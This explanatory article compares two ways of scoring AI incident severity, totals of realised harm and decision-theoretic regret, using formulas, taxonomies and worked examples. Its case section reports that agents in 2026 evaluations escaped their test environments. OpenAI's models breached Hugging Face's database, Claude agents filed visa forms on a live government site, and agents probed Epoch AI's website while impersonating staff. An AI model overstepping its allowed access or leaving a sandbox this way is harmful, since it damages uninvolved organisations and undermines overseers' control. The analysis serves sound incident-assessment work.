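# Scoring the severity of AI incidents: regret against the best available action, or the total of realised harm

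## AI incidents and the purposes of a severity score

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributed to harm, or could have. A severity score is a number or level for how bad an incident was. Companies, regulators and researchers need a score because incidents range from a chatbot's wrong answer to a break-in at another firm, and nobody can give them all the same attention.

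A severity score can measure the damage that resulted from an AI incident, or how far the decisions behind it fell short of the best ones available when people, or the AI system, made them. The two measures often agree, but they differ when a bad decision happens to do no damage or a sound decision ends badly.

The rise of AI agents has made the choice between scoring regret and scoring realised harm more pressing. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites, running code and filling in forms. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent acts directly. In 2026, several agents acted against organisations that had no part in the agents' work.

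### The basic terms

In a hypothetical incident, a shop uses an AI agent to tidy its customer records. The manager tells the agent to clear out a test copy, but the agent deletes the live records instead. The organisation that built the underlying model is the developer, and the shop, which put the model to use, is the deployer. A company that runs its own model in its own tests is both.

A decision point is a moment when the AI system, or the people running it, could have acted differently. The shop incident has at least three, and only the first was the agent's. The agent could have checked which copy it had open. The manager could have withheld the power to delete live records. The developer could have trained the model much earlier, possibly months before the damage, to ask before doing anything it can't undo.

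Realised harm is the harm that actually follows from an incident. If the shop has no backup, the realised harm is the loss of years of order records and a week of trading. If an employee happened to copy the records that morning and the shop restores them over lunch, the same deletion by the agent is a near miss, meaning an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Real near misses are easy to find. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents targeted what were in practice real people and organisations. In *Incident Report*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports that the agents' attempts failed and that, as far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation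 attempts. Some definitions of an AI incident cover only events that directly or indirectly caused harm, and anyone who adopts one of these has no reason to score the 19 instances. The wider definition, which also covers events that "could have" caused harm, allows them to be scored but leaves open how high the scores should be.

### What a severity score is for

People use severity scores for three jobs, and a score that does one of them well may do another badly.

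The most immediate use of a severity score is to help decide which incidents to report or investigate first. Serious investigations take a lot of time and access. After an earlier group of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic signed an agreement for an outside inquiry with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR got wide access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it, and the first agreement runs for eight weeks. No company can do that for every odd thing an agent does, so someone has to sort the events, usually early and often under reporting rules that set their own legal thresholds. At that stage, the damage and the reasons for the agent's decisions may still be unknown, though a record of what the agent did is often the first thing an investigator has.

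A severity score can also help track a trend. A bare count of incidents is a poor guide to whether things are getting worse, because it gives a misdirected form the same weight as a stolen database. The count also depends on what is treated as a separate incident. Willison keeps a tag on his blog for cases in which an AI lab, while testing a model's capacity for cyberattacks, accidentally attacked another organisation for real. The tag holds 20 posts, but a much-discussed break-in can easily fill several. Severity weights help with differences in harm, but not with deciding what to count. A trend also needs a denominator, such as AISI's 122 attempts, since an agent that runs ten times as often has ten times as many chances to go wrong. Scorers also need to apply the same scale from year to year, which is hard when the kinds of incident keep changing.

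The most contentious use of a severity score is comparing developers. A customer choosing between two models, or a regulator deciding which company to inspect, would like to know whose incidents are worse. A company can lose business because of an error in the score. The comparison must also account for differences that have little to do with safety: how much people use each company's models, how closely each company looks for incidents, and how much of what it finds it publishes. A company that reads its transcripts carefully and reports what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

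### Two measures

Under the first measure, the scorer adds up the realised harm, such as injuries, money lost, data exposed and services interrupted. An incident that caused no harm scores zero, even if it could have caused serious harm.

To score an incident by regret, the scorer compares the expected loss from the action taken at each decision point with the expected loss from the best available action, using only the information available at the time. The difference is the regret. It can be large even when no harm followed, and it is zero whenever the best available action was taken, even if the resulting harm was severe.

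"Regret" is a technical word here, and nobody has to feel any. In the shop, the harm total separates the two versions of the story completely: a ruinous week in one, a long lunch in the other. The regret is the same in both, provided that neither the agent nor the manager knew about the morning's backup. (Had the manager known of it, the decision to let the agent loose on the records would have been less of a gamble, and the regret smaller.)

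Harm is also the more established measure, since existing severity scales use it. Regret comes mainly from decision theory, with support from philosophical accounts of what it means to cause harm and from the way other fields review their mistakes. Anyone who applies it to AI incidents is building a new measure from these sources and has to justify it against the scales people already use.

### Three cases from 2026

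On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during what it had intended as an internal test. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes the company as saying it was running several models on a benchmark of cyber capabilities and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The benchmark can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to try. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

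The agents left the test environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's production database. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI had found that agents had breached its own systems, but it learned of the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion only when it contacted the company about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

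The harms these accounts establish are the intrusion itself, the exposure of credentials and the work of finding out what had happened. None of these has an obvious value, so a scorer who wants a harm total must choose a number for a stranger's access to a live database, and two careful people could easily differ by a factor of ten.

The decisions are in some ways easier to see. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's technical report, that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. These signs matter a great deal for regret, because the test may have looked like an acceptable risk before the first one, but carrying on unchanged was a worse choice afterwards, at least for anyone who had seen the sign or should have. OpenAI has since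 slowed some research for security reasons and increased its monitoring of agents during evaluations. Those steps suggest what it could have done earlier, although it took them knowing the outcome.

Anthropic's case is much smaller. On 9 October 2026 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models. One is the submission of a sensitive form on a real website, which Anthropic did not name. In a New York Times passage quoted by Willison, two people with knowledge of the incidents said that the agents had sent 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's site, and that all of them were incomplete and none were processed.

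Anthropic had intended the exercise as practice. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), the agents turned to the live site after the practice environments failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one application went in during May and the other 19 in August, and that Anthropic's reviewers discovered the wider pattern only later, from transcripts. It does not say where these details come from. If the dates are right, there were three months in which somebody could have noticed the first form and prevented the rest. Whether failing to do so counts as a bad decision depends on what the staff could have known in May and whether they should have read the transcripts sooner.

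Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases in its account as "minimal". This is the company's assessment of itself, but the newspaper's two sources also suggest that the visa forms did little harm. At most, the applications took up some officials' time. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, still responded by demanding that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour at once and cooperate with law enforcement, which it called "not optional", as Cross reports. The harm done by 20 unprocessed forms does not easily explain this demand, which covers what agents do without permission, whether or not anyone suffers from it.

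**The probing of Epoch AI's website.** The third case also began as a test, an alignment evaluation involving the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. During the evaluation, in October 2026, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, and impersonated staff. There were three such events. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

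This is better evidence of harmlessness than Anthropic's own assurance, because it comes from the target, which has no motive to play down the damage. But it covers only what Epoch AI could see from its side. The evaluation was a third party's, so a scorer comparing developers must also decide whether to count the events against that firm, the model's developer, or both in some proportion.

Of the three cases, the Hugging Face breach ranks first by realised harm, by a wide margin. The other two are both near zero, which makes them hard to tell from an agent's most innocent slip. Ranking the cases by the quality of the decisions takes more work and may give a different result. The breach probably stays first, given the warnings. But impersonating people while looking for a way into someone else's website seems a good deal worse than submitting a half-finished form, and if the agents failed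 only because Epoch AI's defences held, Epoch AI deserves the credit for limiting the damage.

The companies already grade incidents in both ways, and use the word "severity" for both. In its October account, Anthropic first noted the minimal impact of its cases, which is a statement about harm. It then called the behaviour much less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than its earlier cybersecurity incidents, a judgement that also covers how the model behaved. When it assessed those earlier incidents, Anthropic had found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was reckless in pursuing the task. The severity of both faults varied from one incident to the next, and recklessness can be graded in this way without knowing how much harm it caused.

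Scoring only realised harm still has much in its favour. Realised harm is what victims care about and what they can show to a court or an insurer. Once a scorer adds points for what might have happened, the result depends partly on the scorer's imagination, and a company with many harmless oddities in its files could look more dangerous than one that has hurt people. However, the visa forms did no harm partly because they were incomplete, and nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that the agents left them incomplete out of caution. The next forms might be complete, so it remains an open question whether an event that did little damage should score low.

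## Adding up realised harm

Realised harm is easy to total for the 20 visa forms, which score near zero. Incidents that did damage are harder to score, because somebody has to turn a leaked password, a wrongful arrest and a broken leg into one number.

The procedure itself is simple. The scorer lists the harms that followed from each incident, measures or rates every one, multiplies it by a weight for its type, adds up the results within the incident, and then adds up the incidents. As a formula, the total H is:

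H = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ hᵢₖ

Here i runs over the incidents and k over the types of harm, such as injury or financial loss. The term hᵢₖ is the amount of harm of type k in incident i, and wₖ is how much one unit of that type counts. The inner sum is the severity score of one incident. The outer sum adds these scores for a year, a product or a company. Anyone comparing companies then has to divide each total by exposure.

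Suppose the shop whose agent deleted the customer records has no backup. It loses £20,000 of trade, needs 30 hours of extra work from its staff and lets down 400 customers. At £25 an hour and £10 a customer, the incident scores 24,750. A scorer who thinks letting down a customer should count for £100 gets 60,750 for the same incident, and the customers make up two thirds of the total instead of a sixth. The weights are value judgements, and the most a scorer can do about that is publish them.

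The amounts in this example are real quantities, so 30 hours of work is 30 times one hour. Most reports of AI incidents don't give such amounts. They describe a man whom the police wrongly arrested, or a child whom a video upset, and the scorer has to use a rating such as "minor" or "severe". In that case hᵢₖ is a level on a scale, and level 3 is not necessarily three times as much harm as level 1.

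### Which harms go on the list

Much of the current work on rating AI harm goes back to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's framework, which defines an AI harm as having a harmed entity, a harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The entity can be a person, a company or a stretch of coastline.

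The framework calls a case a "harm event" if harm definitely happened and a "harm issue" if it didn't but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. Only harm events belong in a total of realised harm.

Hoffmann and Frase also divide harm into tangible and intangible. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or a wrecked car. Intangible harm includes psychological harm, discrimination and violations of privacy, and reasonable people often disagree about whether it has happened. One of their examples is a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the game. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

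When CSET adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents drawn mostly from news reports, it stopped separating events from issues for intangible harms such as discrimination or harmful content, because the reports seldom had enough detail. A scorer therefore can't use the taxonomy's labels to tell which of these harms were realised. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that annotators had classified 214 incidents under CSET's adapted taxonomy.

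The 2023 framework has no severity levels and leaves them to future work, but CSET's first taxonomy does have them. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows one overall level for each of 100 incidents: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with most of the rest unclear. The definitions cover harm that "nearly" happened as well as actual harm, so an incident that almost killed someone can be rated "severe", just like one that did. The ratings also look uneven. Annotators recorded deaths in eight of the incidents and rated at most seven as severe or worse, although the definition of "severe" includes the death of a small number of people.

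### The MIT scale

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, now has the fullest set of severity ratings, covering 1,600 incidents from the same database. The Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* defines 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the categories build on CSET's work and include physical harm, financial loss, property damage, differential treatment and loss of privacy. The Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

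Mylius's tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), uses a language model to rate the severity of harms. It calls the model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports and lists the harms. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The model also writes a short justification for every decision, so a person can trace a bad rating to its source.

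Mylius' spot-checks in 2025 suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's, with more variance in the qualitative categories. In a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, usually labelled "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

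The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings. Several language models came at least as close to the consensus as the reviewers had come to each other. So MIT is accurate when it says that its tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but this is not very reassuring. The sample was also tiny, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* notes that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

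The bottom level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, so adding up the raw levels gives every incident at least 13 points, even one that hurt nobody. Counting "negligible" as zero removes this minimum. It also leaves small but real harms out of the total, however many there are.

MIT acknowledges that the scale also misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement, because it rates individual incidents. If a thousand firms each decide not to replace a translator who leaves, no single decision is likely to reach an incident database, so adding up the harms recorded there won't count the lost jobs.

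### Why levels are not amounts

A severity scale shows that level 4 is worse than level 3, but not by how much. Its levels may not be evenly spaced the way kilograms are, so the scorer has to choose a number for each level before adding anything. That choice can determine which of two incidents comes out worse.

In one invented incident, a payroll agent sends several thousand people's wages to the wrong accounts, which scores 4 for financial loss and "negligible" in every other category. In another, a screening tool wrongly rejects a group of would-be tenants, which scores 3 in each of three categories: differential treatment, civil rights and financial loss. All categories have equal weight.

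| Numbers for levels 1 to 5 | Payroll error | Tenant screening |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Tenfold steps: 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

The tenant screening is twice as bad as the payroll error with equal steps, but the payroll error is more than three times as bad with tenfold steps. Both conversions are defensible. Equal steps are the simplest reading of a five-point scale, and tenfold steps make sense if each level stands for roughly ten times as many victims or ten times as much money. The ranking depends on whether one level-4 harm is worse than three level-3 harms, which can't be determined from the ratings.

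An incident that rates at least as high as another in every category, and higher in at least one, scores worse under any conversion that gives higher levels higher numbers, as long as all the weights are positive. Most pairs of incidents that do different kinds of damage, including the payroll error and the tenant screening, can't be ranked this way.

Rating mistakes make the problem worse. If each level scores ten times the one below, a model that rates the payroll error one level too high raises that incident's score from 100 to 1,000. On a chart of levels, it is tolerable for a fifth of incidents to be off by a level or two, but in a total, a few such mistakes could outweigh all the other incidents.

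*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of such a sum, covering 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and 2025. It gives each incident a weight of 1 if its rating was negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe. There were 33 negligible incidents, 39 minor ones, 3 substantial ones and no severe ones, for a total of 180. The negligible incidents contribute 33 points, more than the 30 from the three substantial ones, which include the case in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian.

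Weighting the incidents also changed the trend. The monthly count was flat, while the weighted series rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues treat this as a hint that incidents may be getting more serious. They also point out a large flaw in the ratings, which measure an incident's impact on national security and were not designed to measure injuries. As a result, neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of 2018 counts as severe. Moving those two to the top level would raise the total from 180 to about 275. It would also reduce the upward trend, because both crashes fall in the first half of the period.

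### Two methods for ordered ratings

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid choosing numbers for the levels. They worked with 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, another public repository. Each annotation records a category of harm and the group that suffered it, such as workers, users or the general public.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei and colleagues ranked nine of those groups by severity, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9. For each category of harm, they calculated each group's share of the annotations. They then plotted a curve with the running total of those shares on the horizontal axis and the rank divided by nine on the vertical axis. The score, called AIH, is the area under the curve. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high when most of the harm in a category falls on the groups ranked closest to 9.

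Political and economic harm ranked highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm was lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues then tested how stable this ranking was. It barely changed when they swapped neighbouring groups in the order up to five times, and even deleting 80% of the annotations at random did not move the top and bottom categories.

The method doesn't escape the problem it was designed for, though. Vei and colleagues show that AIH is a linear function of an older measure, the Criticality Index, which is a rescaled average rank. With nine groups, the formula works out as:

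AIH = (average rank − ½) / 9

Political and economic harm therefore has an average rank of about 8.2, and financial and business harm about 5.1. But averaging ranks treats the step from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the step from rank 8 to rank 9. As Vei and colleagues stress, changing the general public's severity value from 9 to 10 doesn't affect the result. That is because the method replaces the values with evenly spaced ranks, so it still assumes equal steps.

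The score also depends heavily on the order of the groups. When Vei and colleagues allowed any order, the score for political and economic harm could fall anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. They call their order illustrative, and it would be hard to defend as a measure of severity, since it ranks any harm to a worker below any harm to a user, even if the worker died and the user lost an afternoon. AIH also can't stand in for a total, because it depends only on shares. A category with ten annotations gets the same score as one with a thousand if the mix of victims is the same.

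*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) later applied the approach to actual severity ratings for 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident has three ratings for each of ten types of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model inferred from the reports. That makes 44,940 ratings in all.

They first calculated AIH from the ratings themselves. This is a better use of AIH because the ranks now describe how bad the harm was. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest, at 0.359, and environmental damage lowest, at 0.250. On the tracker's scale, which runs from 0 to 5 in this dataset, those scores correspond to average ratings of about 1.65 and 1.00. The average of 1.00 means that practically every incident had a "negligible" rating for direct environmental damage.

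The main calculation uses a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve, a tool for studying inequality, to several quantities at once. A Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that the poorest tenth of people, the poorest fifth and so on receive. The Gini index summarises how far the curve falls below a straight line, with 0 for perfect equality. To build a Lorenz zonoid, the analyst takes every possible subset of the units, records the subset's share of the units and of each quantity, and wraps a solid around the resulting points. A solid with a larger volume indicates more inequality.

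Giudici and colleagues used two multidimensional versions of the Gini index to measure how unevenly incidents were spread over the five severity levels, with separate counts for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental damage now ranked first, followed by damage to infrastructure, damage to property, physical harm and harm to democracy. Malicious content ranked last. On one index, the relative distance-Gini, the ranking is the reverse of the AIH ranking for direct harm, apart from one neighbouring pair.

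The reversal occurs because the Gini calculation ignores the order of the severity levels and measures only how tightly the incidents bunch together. A type of harm with every incident at "negligible" therefore scores the same as one with every incident at "catastrophic". Complete bunching at a single level scores 0.462 on the relative distance-Gini, and environmental damage scored 0.461. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports just one incident with a direct environmental rating above negligible.

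Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. These figures don't support that suggestion for environmental damage. The AIH results are a better guide to severity, though averaging ratings still assumes that the steps between them are equal.

### The worst single harm

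A scorer can also avoid the problem of distances by ranking each incident by its worst single harm instead of adding its harms together. MIT's incident view lets users do this by sorting incidents by their highest severity score. The payroll error, with its 4, then outranks the tenant screening, with its three 3s, and the scorer doesn't have to decide how much worse a 4 is than a 3.

The rule still treats a 4 for financial loss as equal to a 4 for loss of privacy. Mylius explicitly declines to claim they are equal and offers the levels only as a relative measure within each category. Taking the worst harm also discards information. If the payroll agent had also exposed everyone's bank details, earning a second 4 for privacy, the score would be the same. Nor can worst-harm scores be meaningfully added up over a year. The scorer can instead count how many incidents reached each level, which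 is less convenient than a total but requires fewer claims that the data can't support.

Singh, in *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification*, proposes a compromise. The harm with the highest weight sets the base score, and the other harms together add half their combined weight, up to a fixed maximum. This is meant to stop many minor harms from equalling one severe harm. If the equal-step numbers from the table serve as the weights, the payroll error scores 3, while the tenant screening scores 4: 2 for its first harm plus half of 4 for the others. The tenant screening still ranks as worse unless the maximum is 1 or less. The ranking therefore depends largely on the maximum, and whoever sets it is deciding how many lesser harms it takes to match a severe one, the same question that the choice of steps raised.

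### Testing the measure

Despite these difficulties, a total of realised harm has the great strength of recording what happened to the victims. Hoffmann and Frase describe how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud using a risk-prediction system. The authority stopped their payments and pushed many of them into debt. Those debts are documented, and their size doesn't depend on what the officials knew or on how reasonable the system looked when they adopted it. A measure that gave this case a low score because everyone involved had acted sensibly would be hard to explain to the families.

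The same case shows how hard it is to put the harms on one scale. The system treated a second nationality as a risk factor and so flagged immigrant families disproportionately. These families suffered discrimination as well as debt, and no market or accounting rule converts one into the other. A scorer who doesn't want to invent a conversion can keep a separate total for each type of harm, but can then rank two incidents only if one is at least as bad as the other on every total. That may not help a regulator who has to choose between two inspections very much.

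**Double counting** is a risk whenever one harm leads to another. Hoffmann and Frase note that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment and so to a financial loss. A scorer then has to decide whether the bill is a new harm or a measure of the old one. If the shop refunds its disappointed customers, the loss passes from them to the shop, and adding both would count it twice. In the invented tenant screening case, all three ratings came from a single set of refusals.

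The total also depends on the number of categories. MIT's counts overlap across categories, because an incident can cause several types of harm. When the tracker went from ten categories to thirteen, psychological harm could add to an incident's score for the first time. Anyone who adds up the ratings has to recalculate the earlier years using the new list, or the total will rise even if the amount of harm doesn't.

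Causation is uncertain in many incidents, but CSET's test for it gives only a yes or no. Harm counts only if it would not have occurred had the AI system been absent or behaved differently, though the AI need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase apply this test to a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. The crash was not an AI harm, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The fatal Uber collision of 2018 was an AI harm, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late.

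Many cases are less clear than these. In the shop, the records would have survived if the agent, the manager or the developer had acted differently. Each passes the test, so counting the whole loss against each would triple the total. Splitting the loss between them needs a rule that neither the test nor the formula contains. The test also requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, so even a total of realised harm depends partly on events that never took place.

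The measure departs furthest from most people's sense of severity when it scores near misses. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. They would call it a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and a harm issue if the junction is empty. The software fault is the same in all three cases, but only the collision adds to the total, unless the pedestrian is injured while jumping clear. CSET's first taxonomy erred in the other direction by allowing a near-death to count as severely as a death. To give the near miss a score between zero and that of a death, a scorer needs to know how likely the death was, and the formula has no term for that.

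## Scoring each decision against the best available action

The regret measure accounts for probability because it scores a decision by its expected loss, which is the average of all the losses that could follow, weighted by their probability. If a self-driving car's failure to detect a red light had a one in fifty chance of killing a pedestrian, that chance counts toward the score whether or not the pedestrian is killed.

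### The regret of one decision

Let sₜ stand for the information available at decision point t, and aₜ for the action that the agent or person took. The regret at that point is:

rₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − L*(sₜ)

Q is the expected loss from taking the chosen action and then making the best choice at every later decision point. L* is the smallest expected loss possible from any available action, given the same information. Regret is Q minus L*, so it is never negative. An incident's severity score is the sum of the regrets at its decision points.

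The losses used to calculate regret are the same weighted harms as in the total of realised harm, so a scorer who can't put a value on a stranger's access to a live database can't calculate a regret for it either.

Regret should be calculated using the probabilities that the evidence supported at the time, even if the agent believed something else. If we scored Claude's actions in Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity incidents by its own beliefs, we would be excusing those actions because it misread the evidence, and overconfident agents would get low regret scores.

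Evidence that the agent never looked for is harder to handle. The simplest solution is to count looking for it as an available action. The shop's agent could have checked which copy of the customer records it had open, with almost no effort. Suppose that, judging by the file names, there was a one in twenty chance that these were the live records, and that losing them would cost the shop £24,750. Deleting without checking then had an expected loss of about £1,240, and nearly all of that is regret because checking first would have avoided it.

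### A worked example

Suppose an agent is about to change a company's database. It can make a backup first, which costs $1,000 and removes any further risk, or it can skip the backup. If it skips the backup, there is a 10% chance that a warning appears. Without a warning, nothing goes wrong. After a warning, the agent can stop, which costs $20,000, or continue, with a 50% chance of losing $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing nothing.

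The agent skips the backup, gets the warning and continues.

The calculation starts with the last decision and works backwards. After the warning, stopping has a loss of 20 and continuing has an average loss of 50, so L* is 20 and the regret of continuing is 30. At the start, the backup has a loss of 1. Skipping it has a 10% chance of leading to the warning, where the best choice has a loss of 20, so skipping has an average loss of 2. L* is therefore 1, and the regret of skipping is also 1.

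The incident scores 31 whether the company loses 100 or nothing, because the final toss-up comes after the last decision. The total of realised harm would be 100 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Q assumes the best choices from then on, so each mistake counts only once. If Q used the agent's actual later choice instead, skipping the backup would have an expected loss of 5 (a 10% chance of an expected loss of 50) and a regret of 4. Three of those four points would come from ignoring the warning, for which the agent already has a regret of 30.

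The assumption fails when someone else makes the later choices. Suppose a manager deployed the agent knowing that it always skips backups and ignores warnings, and could have set up an automatic backup for 1. If the scorer calculates Q as though everyone will choose perfectly, the manager's regret is wrongly zero, because a perfect agent would have made the backup unprompted. The scorer has to treat the agent's known habits as part of the manager's situation. The expected loss is then 5 and the manager's regret is 4. Adding this 4 to the agent's 31 would count the same recklessness twice, so the agent and the manager need separate scores.

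### How regret and realised harm fit together

Any realised loss is the sum of an unavoidable loss, the regret of each decision, and luck. The unavoidable loss is the expected loss if every decision is the best available. Luck is the difference between the realised loss and the average loss from the decisions made.

To derive this, let cₜ be any loss that occurs after the decision at point t and before the next one. The decision-maker then faces a new situation, sₜ₊₁, in which the best choices have an expected loss of L*(sₜ₊₁). The luck term measures how much worse this is than the average result of the action:

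uₜ = cₜ + L*(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Q is by definition the average of cₜ + L*(sₜ₊₁) over everything that could happen next, so the luck term averages zero. Adding the regret to the luck term cancels Q:

rₜ + uₜ = cₜ + L*(sₜ₊₁) − L*(sₜ)

The last step is to add up these equations for all the decision points. Every L* between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel too. The incident causes no more losses after it ends, so the final L* is zero. This leaves:

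realised loss = L*(s₁) + Σₜ rₜ + Σₜ uₜ

Here L*(s₁) is the unavoidable loss. In the database example, the terms add up correctly in both cases:

| | The company loses 100 | The company loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1 | 1 |
| Regret of skipping the backup | 1 | 1 |
| Luck: the warning appears | 18 | 18 |
| Regret of continuing | 30 | 30 |
| Luck: the result of continuing | 50 | −50 |
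| Realised loss | 100 | 0 |

The warning counts as 18 points of bad luck because it raised the expected loss, given the best choices, from 2 to 20. If no warning had appeared, the luck term would have been −2. A 10% chance of 18 and a 90% chance of −2 average to zero. "Unavoidable" is slightly misleading, since in the right-hand column the company avoids the loss through a reckless gamble that pays off.

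In the shop case, the same accounting assigns about £1,240 of the £24,750 to regret and nearly all the rest, about 95% of the total, to bad luck. An agent that made twenty such deletions would destroy the live records once on average, and its twenty regrets would add up to the full £24,750.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, use the same identity. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) derived it by treating chance as an imaginary second player called "nature". The total reward from one run is the average reward, plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effects of nature's actions (luck). The average can be calculated for any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions. For the best policy, the skill terms are the regrets with a minus sign. Unlike the formula above, their version gives less weight to later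 rewards.

Averaging the identity over many runs removes the luck and gives the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies as a sum of differences between single actions. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford with one of the first statements of the lemma, in 2002. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as a kind of credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to a result.

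If the database agent always skips the backup and always continues after a warning, for example, it loses 5 per run on average, which is 4 more than the best policy's loss of 1. Its regret is 1 on every run and another 30 on the tenth of runs with a warning, which also averages 4 per run.

So over many runs, regret matches realised harm once the scorer subtracts the unavoidable loss. The two differ on single incidents, where luck can outweigh everything else. The match also depends on counting every run. In 1,000 runs, about 900 would pass without a warning, and nobody would report them as incidents, although the agent took a bad risk in each one.

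### Hindsight regret and other measures with the same name

Hindsight regret is the same shortfall, judged after the outcome is known. If the company loses 100, the agent's hindsight regret is 99, because a backup would have cost only 1. If the company loses nothing, hindsight regret is 0, because no other action would have turned out better. The agent's regret is 31 in both cases.

Hindsight regret also penalises prudence. An agent that makes the backup has no ordinary regret, but its hindsight regret is 1 in the 95% of cases where skipping the backup and ignoring any warning would have lost nothing. On average, the reckless agent's hindsight regret is 4.95 and the careful agent's is 0.95, and the difference of 4 is the same as for ordinary regret. Hindsight regret is therefore adequate for comparing two agents over a very large number of runs, but it is a poor way to score a single incident,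 because it gives the best possible score to a reckless gamble that succeeds.

The original concept in decision theory is close to hindsight regret. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the concept to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage, and the name to a paper by John Milnor from the same year. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), the measure is the difference between what a person could gain if they knew the true state of the world for certain and what their actual choice gains in that state. Savage preferred to call this "loss", because "regret" seemed "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out about the loss.

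Savage's measure leaves out anything that the decision could not have affected. In one example, a player guesses which of three coins is the odd one out, and pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny. The tax is not counted, because the player would owe it whatever the guess. The regret measure likewise excludes unavoidable loss.

The "minimax regret" rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, without using probabilities. In the database example, continuing after a warning could lead to a hindsight regret of 99, and planning to skip the backup but stop at any warning could lead to one of 20. Making the backup could lead to a regret of only 1, so it is the choice under the rule. However, Savage didn't think anyone could defend the rule in all cases. For an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970, the rule amounts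 to deciding by coin toss, whatever the person knows about cars. This is a serious fault for scoring incidents, because the scorer wants to include how likely the harm was.

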